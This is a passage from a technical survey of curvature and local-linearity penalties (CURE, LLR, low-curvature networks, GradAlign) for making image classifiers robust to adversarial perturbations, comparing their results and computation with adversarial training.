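A gradient penalty acts only at the training images. In the Swin-B experiment, the gradient grew faster with distance from the image after training with this penalty than after adversarial training. A curvature penalty limits this growth by training the network so that its gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. The best-known curvature penalty is CURE (curvature regularization), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed partly to find out why adversarial training works.

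### What adversarial training does to curvature

They started from the adversarial fine-tuning described earlier, which used adversarial examples made with DeepFool. It brought a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD close to its accuracy under FGSM and sharply reduced the large eigenvalues of its input Hessian, which they computed for 100 test images. Before fine-tuning, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were very large.

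These measurements alone can't show that a flatter loss makes a network robust, because adversarial training might flatten the loss as a by-product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore trained networks for low curvature without running an attack, to see whether they would become robust.

### From eigenvalues to two gradients

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Squaring makes negative eigenvalues count too, and it gives the largest ones the most weight. The sum equals the trace of H², but for a CIFAR-10 image H has about 9.4 million entries, far too many to compute at every training step. Random vectors give an estimate without the full matrix. If the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers, then

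λ₁² + … + λ_d² = average of ‖Hz‖²

For example, if an image has two pixels and H has eigenvalues 10 and 1, then ‖Hz‖² is 100z₁² + z₂² in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. Each squared entry of z averages 1, so ‖Hz‖² averages 101, the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

The product Hz doesn't require H either, because two gradients a short distance apart approximate it:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

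Estimates from random directions are noisy. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives their variance. If one eigenvalue ν is much larger than the rest, the estimate from a single random vector averages ν² but has a standard deviation of about 1.4ν². Slightly more than half of draws fall below half the true value. Averaging over many vectors would fix this, but each vector requires another gradient computation.

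CURE instead uses one direction chosen for its high curvature, the sign of the input gradient scaled to an L2 norm of 1. This is also the direction of the FGSM step. The training loss becomes

ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where the constant γ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h².

Penalizing curvature along one direction can be enough because only a few eigenvalues are large. If z has length 1 and its cosine with the most curved direction u is c, then ‖Hz‖² is at least c²ν². For a random direction on CIFAR-10, c² averages 1/3,072. The gradient's average cosine with u is 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, which corresponds to about 18% and 81% of ν². These cosines are for the gradient itself rather than its sign, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the two gave almost the same results.

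Networks trained with CURE don't seem to satisfy the penalty just by moving their curvature into other directions, though in principle they could. During training, the sum of squared eigenvalues, estimated from 100 random directions per image, fell along with the penalized quantity.

The step h sets the distance over which the gradient has to stay steady. In a ReLU network, it has to be long enough to cross several linear regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and held it there. They give pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where a step of 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each one by only 0.027 levels, about 1/300 of an 8/255 budget. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same h would move each value by 6.9 levels, most of the budget. The longer distance better fits their stated aim of measuring larger-scale changes in the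 gradient, so anyone reusing this setting should check the scale first.

### CURE's results at 8/255

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had finished ordinary training. They tested a ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and took the adversarial training figures from the paper by Madry and colleagues.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy, 8/255 |
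|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The paper calls this robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. The gap is 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one, where CURE also loses 4.2 points of clean accuracy. Still, going from 0% to 41.4% without training on adversarial examples is good evidence that low curvature helps cause robustness.

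The results on SVHN are similar. A ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 28.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 12/255 and 91.1% on clean images. Another group's adversarially trained network had 33% and 93%.

Stronger attacks and a gradient-free attack confirmed CURE's robustness. On the WideResNet, PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at randomly altered images, was less effective than attacks using the true gradient, as expected, and left accuracy at 44.5%. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on both CURE networks and obtained 38.5% for the WideResNet and 33.7% for the ResNet-18. These are 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures, about the same as the 3.0 points that Madry and colleagues' network lost in the same test. Several other defenses lost more than 20 points.

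Under AutoAttack, the CURE WideResNet is 5.5 points less accurate than Madry and colleagues' network. CURE compares less favorably with adversarial training that takes less computation. Croce and Hein also tested a network that Wong and colleagues had trained with a single-step attack from a random starting point. Its clean accuracy was 83.3%, nearly the same as CURE's 83.1%, but it was more accurate than CURE under AutoAttack, at 43.2%.

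Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap to adversarial training may come from effects beyond the second order, which their analysis leaves out, or from a poor choice of γ and h. The activation function may matter too, and Qin and colleagues later retrained CURE with the smooth activation softplus. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that CURE penalizes changes in the gradient but not its size, so a steep, perfectly straight slope adds nothing to the penalty.

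The penalty also saves less computation than the reported comparisons suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare two backward passes for the penalty with about ten for a strong attack, and 20 epochs of fine-tuning with adversarial training from scratch. But their own adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also took only 20 epochs. The schedule is short because it starts from a trained network, which either method can do.

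### Other ways to use the Hessian

CURE's gradient direction only approximates the direction of highest curvature, and later methods search for that direction itself. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a penalty on the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue and uses gradient ascent to find the corresponding direction. In preliminary tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, this penalty made networks more robust than a gradient penalty did.

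Cui and colleagues show that this search is closely related to power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it settles on the dominant direction. They replace it with the Lanczos algorithm, which usually needs fewer multiplications. Each multiplication still takes extra passes through the network, so a more accurate direction is worthwhile only if it helps more than the attack steps that could be run instead. Their method did better than earlier Jacobian and Hessian penalties on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), but they tested against 20-step PGD, which is a weak basis for ranking regularizers.

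In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) used the gradient and the Hessian to penalize an upper bound on the quadratic estimate of the worst-case loss. A confident classifier's loss is nearly flat at the clean image, so the penalty would have almost no effect there. They therefore computed both the loss and the penalty at a perturbed image, reached by a random start and one FGSM step within half the budget. As a result, the method still uses a one-step attack, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

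SOAR did well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN against PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but Ma and colleagues, who developed it, report that it is vulnerable to AutoAttack. CURE withstood AutoAttack, so not all curvature penalties share this weakness, but SOAR shows that including the Hessian doesn't prevent misleading results.

Curvature estimates can also improve the attack in adversarial training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after a single step. If the slope has halved, it should reach zero at twice the distance, where the loss would peak. SORA uses such estimates to set the maximum step length for the next batch. The later slope comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, so the estimate adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report robustness equal to or better than that of earlier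 single-step methods. A penalty that needs several extra passes is harder to justify when adversarial training takes so little computation.

### Networks built for low curvature

All the penalties so far measure curvature at or near training images. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) instead limits curvature everywhere by building the network from low-curvature layers.

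Normalized curvature measures curvature relative to the gradient. It is the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the norm of the gradient, with a tiny constant added to the norm to avoid division by zero. The normalization is needed because a small Hessian may only reflect a small gradient. Halving a loss function, for example, halves both its gradient and its Hessian but leaves its shape as curved as before. Beyond a distance of 2 divided by the normalized curvature, curvature can affect the loss more than the gradient does.

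For a single layer s(wx) with one input, the slope is ws′ and the second derivative is w²s″, so the normalized curvature is |w| times that of the activation s. It increases with a larger weight or a more sharply bending activation. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound on the normalized curvature of a whole network that has a similar form. Their bound sums the curvature of each layer, multiplied by how much the earlier layers can stretch their input. It holds for every image and contains no input gradient, so a penalty based on it needs only the usual single backward pass.

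Their networks have three special parts:

- The activation is a softplus shifted to pass through zero, (1/β) log((1 + e^{βz})/2). A large β makes it almost a ReLU, and a β near zero makes it almost the straight line z/2. Training learns β for each layer and penalizes large values.
- Spectral normalization divides the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by its largest stretching factor, so that the layer can't increase any distance.
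- A modified batch normalization, the operation that rescales a layer's outputs, has a learned upper limit on its stretching factor. The penalty includes the logarithm of this limit.

Srinivas and colleagues compared the design with other methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They attacked the models using PGD with small perturbations, up to 0.2 in L2 norm. For adversarial training, they used PGD-3 with perturbations of up to 0.1.

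| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.1 | L2 budget 0.2 | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 19.7 | 271 | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 22.0 | 70 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 8.9 | 89 | 270 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 9.9 | 25 | 350 |
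| CURE | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 8.9 | 116 | 500 |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 8.0 | 64 | 500 |

Low curvature alone provided little defense. The special layers cut normalized curvature by almost three quarters but raised accuracy under attack by only about two points at either budget. The gradient was still so large that the first-order term could raise the loss by about 2 at a budget of 0.1, more than enough to change most predictions.

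CURE's row is the most surprising. In this version, CURE reduced the gradient exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, left slightly more curvature, and gave nearly the same robustness, but took almost twice as long. An epoch with CURE took as long as one with PGD-3. At these budgets and strengths, CURE was in effect a slower gradient penalty, and it is faster only than adversarial training that uses more than three attack steps.

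The low-curvature network with a gradient penalty came closest to adversarial training and took 70% as long per epoch. The gap was 0.1 points at a perturbation budget of 0.05, then 1.3, 1.8 and 2.3 points at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The paper reports better clean accuracy for the combination, but the 0.3-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Even the largest budget is less than half the 0.5 usually used on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at standard perturbation sizes.

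Stronger attacks gave the same ranking. Under the targeted adaptive PGD attack from AutoAttack, accuracy was 50.1% with CURE, 50.3% with the gradient penalty, 52.5% with the combination and 55.2% with adversarial training. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy less for all four methods, which is evidence against gradient masking.

Adding a gradient penalty to CURE raised its accuracy under the targeted attack from 50.1% to 60.8%, well above adversarial training. This suggests that the original CURE did too little to reduce the gradient's size. The combination isn't clearly better than adversarial training, though, because its clean accuracy fell to 74.2%, compared with 75.5% for the adversarially trained network, and adversarial training with a larger budget would probably also gain robustness and lose clean accuracy. The penalty would, if anything, add computation, and CURE already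 took as long per epoch as PGD-3.

Some of the special layers may be unnecessary. Normalized curvature was 69 with the full design, but 57 with only the new activation and 66 with only the modified batch normalization. With only spectral normalization, the slowest part, it was 359, higher than in the ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that batch normalization undid the effect of spectral normalization. They still recommend controlling every layer, since in another architecture an uncontrolled layer could offset the effect of the controlled ones.

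Minimizing the curvature of activations may also be a mistake at larger perturbation budgets. For adversarial training at 8/255, Yu and colleagues found that the best range for the activation's largest second derivative was 4 to 10, which corresponds to a β between 16 and 40 for softplus. Below that range, robust accuracy fell, which they attribute to the network losing its ability to represent complicated functions. A penalty that keeps lowering β could therefore reduce robustness along with curvature.

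Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. This held for every training method they checked, including their own, and resembles what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw with PGD training. Normalized curvature hardly differed between training and test images. Limits on curvature therefore seem to generalize to new images better than limits on the gradient, but robustness depends on both.

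### Stable explanations

Much of the recent work on input curvature aims to protect explanations of a prediction rather than the prediction itself. A saliency map marks the pixels that influenced a network's prediction, and the simplest kind is the input gradient. An attacker can change an image slightly so that the predicted class stays the same but the map marks entirely different pixels.

Stable gradient maps and robustness to attack have different requirements. Over a short distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r times the normalized curvature, as a fraction of its original size. Low normalized curvature is therefore enough for a stable map, however steep the loss. A linear classifier's gradient points along the same line for every image, but the classifier may still be very easy to fool. Srinivas and colleagues' networks are a less extreme example. Their design, combined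 with a gradient penalty, made gradients about ten times as stable as in an ordinary network but improved accuracy under attack much less.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, obtained stable attribution maps without a penalty by using a large learning rate in ordinary training. Such training can't settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this also lowers the curvature with respect to the pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured how far an attacker could turn the gradient, on a scale from 0 to 2.

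| Training | Clean accuracy | Largest change in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues call their explicit penalty curvature regularization, but its formula penalizes the size of the input gradient. Training with it took about four times as long as ordinary training, and the large learning rate matched its results without the extra training time. These figures describe only the maps, so they give no reason to expect that a large learning rate would protect predictions against PGD. A stable map also doesn't imply an accurate model. In another variant, replacing the ReLUs with a smoother activation after training reduced the largest change to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

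*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) traces the stability of gradient maps in a one-layer model to the activation's curvature and the size of the weights. Its proposed method smooths the network's intermediate feature maps during adversarial training, so it still requires the inner attack.

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalizes second and higher derivatives with respect to the input to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. On MNIST, the strongest penalties reduced the average mismatch from 0.012 to 0.008 and left accuracy at about 98%. With a fifth of the training labels deliberately wrong, a strong penalty on the second to fourth derivatives gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for an equally strong penalty on the first derivative alone. Poschl measured accuracy and confidence only on unattacked images.

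## Penalizing departures from local linearity

CURE measures how the gradient changes over a short distance from the image, so it protects against perturbations at the edge of the budget only if the loss curves in much the same way there. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches the whole budget for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear prediction, then trains the network to shrink that difference. This search is a short attack, so LLR shortens the inner loop of adversarial training but does not remove it.

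### The linearity gap

For an image x with input gradient g, the largest error of the linear prediction ℓ(x) + g · δ within the budget is

γ(ε) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g · δ|

This resembles Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε), except that γ belongs to a single image and also counts losses that fall below the prediction.

A bound on the attacker's gain follows in two lines. Adding and subtracting the linear term gives

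ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g · δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g · δ]

The bracket is never larger than γ(ε) in absolute value, so for every perturbation within the budget

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g · δ| + γ(ε)

The proof requires only a gradient at x, whereas the bound behind CURE relies on a quadratic expansion. However, γ, like ω, requires too much computation to find exactly for a large network.

Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ gives a loss of 0.2 + 2δ + 50δ², and the budget is 0.1. At δ = 0.1 the linear prediction is 0.4 and the true loss is 0.9, so γ is 0.5. The loss has risen by 0.7, which equals the bound of 0.2 + 0.5. Halving the budget halves the linear term to 0.1 and divides γ by four, to 0.125.

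### The objective and the training loop

LLR minimizes

ℓ(x) + λ γ(ε) + μ |g · δ\*|

where δ\* is the perturbation with the largest prediction error and the constants λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. A training step goes as follows:

1. A forward and a backward pass compute the loss and the gradient g at the clean image.
2. The search starts from a random perturbation δ within the budget. It can't start from zero, because the prediction error and its slope are both zero there.
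3. Each search step computes the gradient at x + δ, compares it with g to find the direction in which the prediction error grows, moves δ that way, and clips it to the budget.
4. After the last search step, the network computes the loss at x + δ\*, which gives both penalties.
5. A final backward pass yields the derivative with respect to the weights. Both penalties contain g, so this is double backpropagation.

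In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer asks why the last term in the objective uses only the direction δ\*, when penalizing the size of g would cover every direction. If δ\* were perpendicular to g, the term would be zero however steep the loss was. This is probably rare, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient tends to point along the direction of greatest curvature.

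Qin and colleagues also show that a small γ already limits the linear term. If p is the probability of the correct class and the loss is the cross-entropy, then approximately

|g · δ| ≤ √(2γ/p)

The approximation treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels. The cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so a change in the logits that raises the loss also makes the loss curve. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line, which a curvature penalty would miss, should therefore not occur at an image that the network classifies correctly with some confidence. But the limit shrinks only with the square root of γ. With p = 0.9, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit only from 0.47 to 0.15.

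Penalizing the linear term improves robustness. Removing this penalty reduced accuracy under the strongest attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet at 4/255.

### Two search steps against two attack steps

The idea for LLR came from an experiment with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with between 1 and 16 PGD steps and measured γ during training. With one or two steps, γ was around 10. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a linear prediction that can be off by 10 is useless. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1.

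They then trained a slightly narrower network, WideResNet-28-8, with one or two steps of either method, leaving out LLR's linear term. The strongest attack in these tests, Multi-Targeted, goes through the wrong classes in turn, maximizing the difference between each one's logit and the correct class's logit. It takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

| Training | Inner steps | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest attack |
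|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | WideResNet-28-10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 4 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| Adversarial | 16 | WideResNet-28-10 | 86.78% | 46.14% |
| Adversarial | 2 | WideResNet-28-8 | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 1 | WideResNet-28-8 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | WideResNet-28-8 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With two steps, LLR gave a robust network and adversarial training did not. The convoluted loss surface that defeats a short attack also raises γ, so LLR penalizes it. This probably answers another question from the NeurIPS reviewers, who asked why minimizing an upper bound should work better than minimizing the attacked loss itself. The advantage holds only when the inner search is short, though one step is too few even for LLR.

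The saving in computation is less clear. An LLR batch with M search steps takes about 2M + 6 passes through the network: two at the clean image, 2M for the search, one for the loss at x + δ\*, and three for the final backward pass through all of these. Two-step LLR therefore takes about 10 passes, the same as four-step adversarial training. On the wider network, four-step training reached 45.91%, 1.4 points more than LLR, while LLR had 2.8 points higher clean accuracy. With the same amount of computation, the two methods performed about equally well. LLR saves a lot of computation only when compared with adversarial training that uses many more steps than seem necessary.

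### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-8 with each of four methods, using softplus throughout.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step sign attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has higher accuracy than LLR under the weaker attack but lower accuracy under the stronger one. Its accuracy falls 8.0 points between the two, while LLR's falls 3.1. Qin and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained network masks its gradients slightly. A network with a small γ should lose little accuracy under a stronger attack, because extra attack steps gain nothing when the loss is linear.

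*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this link with more recent evidence. The study tested 42 pretrained image networks with PGD at a fixed perturbation size. For each image, it measured how much more ten steps reduced the correct class's lead than one step did, relative to the linear prediction. Increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps reduced one network's accuracy from 60.1% to 8.4%. Networks with a larger excess in the first measurement tended to lose more accuracy from the added steps (rank correlation 0.81), while accuracy under the ten-step attack was almost uncorrelated with the size of the drop (−0.01).

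The retrained CURE was 7.9 points more accurate under the strongest attack than the published version, which had 80.76% clean accuracy and 37.57% under the same attack. Softplus does not explain all of this gain, because Qin and colleagues also changed the learning rate schedule, which they consider largely responsible for their strong baselines. A separate pair of adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 networks isolates the activation's effect better, with 49.79% for softplus and 46.89% for ReLU. Even the improved CURE was less accurate under attack than adversarial training, by 3.4 points, and LLR, by 5.7 points.

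The comparison with TRADES is less convincing. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually reach 84% to 85% clean accuracy, so these baselines, at 87% to 88%, had probably not been tuned for robustness. The original TRADES network had 84.91% clean accuracy and 52.58% accuracy under the strongest attack. LLR's best result, on the WideResNet-40-8, was 52.81%, a lead of only 0.2 points over a network of a different shape.

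Training these LLR networks also took more computation than ten-step adversarial training, which needs 22 passes per batch. The smaller architecture used 10 search steps, or roughly 26 passes per batch, and the larger used 15, or roughly 36. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore evidence that penalizing departures from linearity makes a network robust at 8/255, but not that it does so with less computation than adversarial training.

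AutoAttack confirmed the robustness of the larger LLR network. Of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, it was the only one whose accuracy, 52.84%, did not fall below the published figure. The gradient-free Square Attack alone left its accuracy at 60.0%, far higher than the gradient-based attacks did, as expected for a network without gradient masking.

| Method, CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
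|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial, Rice and colleagues (2020) | 85.3% | 53.4% |

LLR was nearly nine points more robust than the original adversarial training. Rice and colleagues later found that adversarial training overfits and that stopping it early largely prevents this. Their network was 0.6 points more robust than LLR and one point less accurate on clean images. By 2023, adversarial training without additional data had reached 61.1% robust accuracy.

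### ImageNet at 4/255 and 16/255

On ImageNet, LLR used much less computation than its baseline. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using two search steps for LLR and 30 PGD steps for adversarial training. On 128 TPU cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36. For the larger budget, they compared LLR with another group's published networks, one of which has denoising layers.

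| Budget | Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial, denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial, denoising layers | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

The attack used 1,000 images and did not try each wrong class in turn, because on ImageNet that could take days even on 50 GPUs. At this sample size, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so LLR's 7.3-point lead at 4/255 is too large to be chance.

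LLR's result may still depend a lot on the activation function. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained the same ResNet-152 architecture with single-step adversarial training at 4/255. With ReLU, its accuracy under 200-step PGD was 39.4%, nearly the same as Qin and colleagues' adversarial baseline. With SiLU, its accuracy was 46.0% under the same attack and 73.9% on clean images, both within about a point of LLR. On a ResNet-50, every smooth activation they tried raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 points over ReLU.

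LLR used softplus, but the description of the ImageNet experiment doesn't make clear whether the adversarial baseline did too. If that baseline used ReLU, the activation could explain most of the gap. Xie and colleagues tested with a weaker attack than Qin and colleagues did, so their 46.0% might fall by a few points under the stronger one. But their method needs about 4 passes per batch, less than half as many as two-step LLR. They later reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy with a larger, better architecture.

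The fivefold speedup also depends on the 30-step baseline. Adversarial training with 30 steps takes 62 passes and LLR takes 10, a ratio of about six, which is close to the measured five. PGD-3 training, which is now normal on ImageNet, takes 8, so it would be slightly faster than LLR.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, every method's accuracy under attack fell below 8%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than plain adversarial training's. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large to be a sensible test. In one photograph of a bobsled, their attack changed the picture itself, erasing the curb beside the track and adding faint images of other objects to the white background.

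The training schedule may have contributed to LLR's poor result. According to the paper, the budget rose gradually from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training lasted only 55. If both figures are right and the increase was steady, the budget never exceeded about 10/255.

### LLR in other hands

Other researchers have not reproduced LLR's lead over adversarial training. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues retrained models on CIFAR-10 with LLR, CURE and ten-step adversarial training, and tested them with AutoAttack.

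| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| PGD-10 | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

Here LLR is 4.8 points behind adversarial training at 8/255 and 7.9 points behind at 16/255, and slightly behind CURE. The paper groups LLR with single-step methods, so part of the difference may come from a shorter search than the 10 or 15 steps used in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that an epoch takes about three times as long as with FGSM training because of double backpropagation. Based on the number of passes, five-step adversarial training takes roughly the same time.

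LLR did much worse in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which used its own implementation. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, accuracy under a multi-targeted attack was 14.6% with LLR and 42.1% with adversarial training. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and small images, the figures were 50.2% and 81.9%, although the perturbation budget was only 1.3/255.

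These networks had kept unusually high clean accuracy. The LLR network reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10, about five points more than Qin and colleagues' main LLR networks and eight more than the adversarially trained network in the same study. That suggests the penalty was too weak to be effective. The study was designed to compare how smooth the networks were, not to find the best settings for each method, and it reports a single run of each, so it mainly shows that LLR is easy to set up badly.

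### How far LLR breaks the small-budget rule

LLR is an exception to the claim that regularizers match adversarial training only when perturbations are small. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty and the original CURE had both fallen behind, LLR did better than adversarial training on the same architecture with the same activation, and AutoAttack confirmed its accuracy. In *A Closer Look*, however, LLR was 32 points behind even at 1.3/255. Whether a regularizer can keep up therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and how much of the budget it covers, as well as on the size of the perturbation.

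A weaker form of the rule still holds. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget, LLR's robust accuracy fell from 90% to 68% of adversarial training's. One possible reason is that the effect of curvature grows with the square of the budget. LLR's clean accuracy also fell sharply in both experiments that used a budget of 16/255.

LLR is also weak evidence that a regularizer can do without the attack, because it covers the whole perturbation budget by searching it with successive gradient steps, as PGD does. Its success at 8/255 supports penalizing nonlinearity, but it leaves open whether a penalty computed only at or near the clean image could do the same.

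## Linearity penalties in single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training needs only half as many passes per batch as PGD-3, so it is the first baseline for any regularizer meant to save computation. Its main weakness is that it can suddenly fail, leaving the network with no robustness. The GradAlign and ELLE penalties are designed to prevent this by keeping the loss close to linear within the perturbation budget, so they are used with the single-step attack rather than in place of it.

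### Fast adversarial training

Most researchers considered single-step training too weak until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free*. Their method, FGSM-RS, starts from a random perturbation η, with every entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and then takes a slightly longer step than FGSM:

δ = clip(η + 1.25ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + η)), −ε, +ε)

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the step is 10/255. A pixel perturbation that starts at −6/255 and moves up ends at +4/255. One that starts at +3/255 would reach +13/255, so clipping reduces it to +8/255. About 62% of pixel perturbations still end at the edge of the budget, and the rest end inside it.

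Wong and colleagues also described a failure of single-step training called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed clean accuracy. The failure affects the whole dataset at once, and a network rarely recovers without intervention.

The random start prevents the collapse only at moderate budgets. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which draws the starting noise from a range twice the budget, takes a step of ε, and omits the clipping. It needs no more computation than FGSM-RS and avoids the collapse at larger budgets.

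### How the loss bends

Suppose t is the fraction of the FGSM step that an attacker has taken, and the loss along the way is

ℓ(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t)

The loss is 0.1 at the clean image and at the end of the step, but 2.1 halfway, where the correct class has a probability of 12%. FGSM jumps to the end and finds an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently, so training has little to correct. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at the high-loss point halfway.

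Teymourian and colleagues found this kind of bump in collapsed networks and called it epsilon overfitting. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with plain FGSM, had 38.2% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all three budgets. Accuracy that rises with the budget is one of the signs of gradient masking described earlier.

Their explanation is that a fixed step always lands at about the same distance from the image, so the network can learn to lower the loss only at that distance. Once the attacked images are easier to classify than the clean ones, training on them distorts the loss further.

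### GradAlign

A single step works well if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore add a penalty called GradAlign to the loss on FGSM examples:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η))]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and 2λ when they point in opposite directions. In the example above, the slope is 8 at the clean image and negative everywhere beyond the halfway point, so a random point there would receive the full penalty of 2λ.

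For small perturbations, the penalty depends on how curvature turns the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues derive an approximation for a closely related measure, and the same expansion gives

1 − cos ≈ ½ ‖(Hη)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the input gradient, H is the Hessian, and (Hη)⊥ is the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to g. A steep but straight slope therefore adds nothing. Neither does a slope that falls from 8 to 1 without changing direction, although the linear prediction would then be far off. GradAlign leaves the size of the gradient to the FGSM examples.

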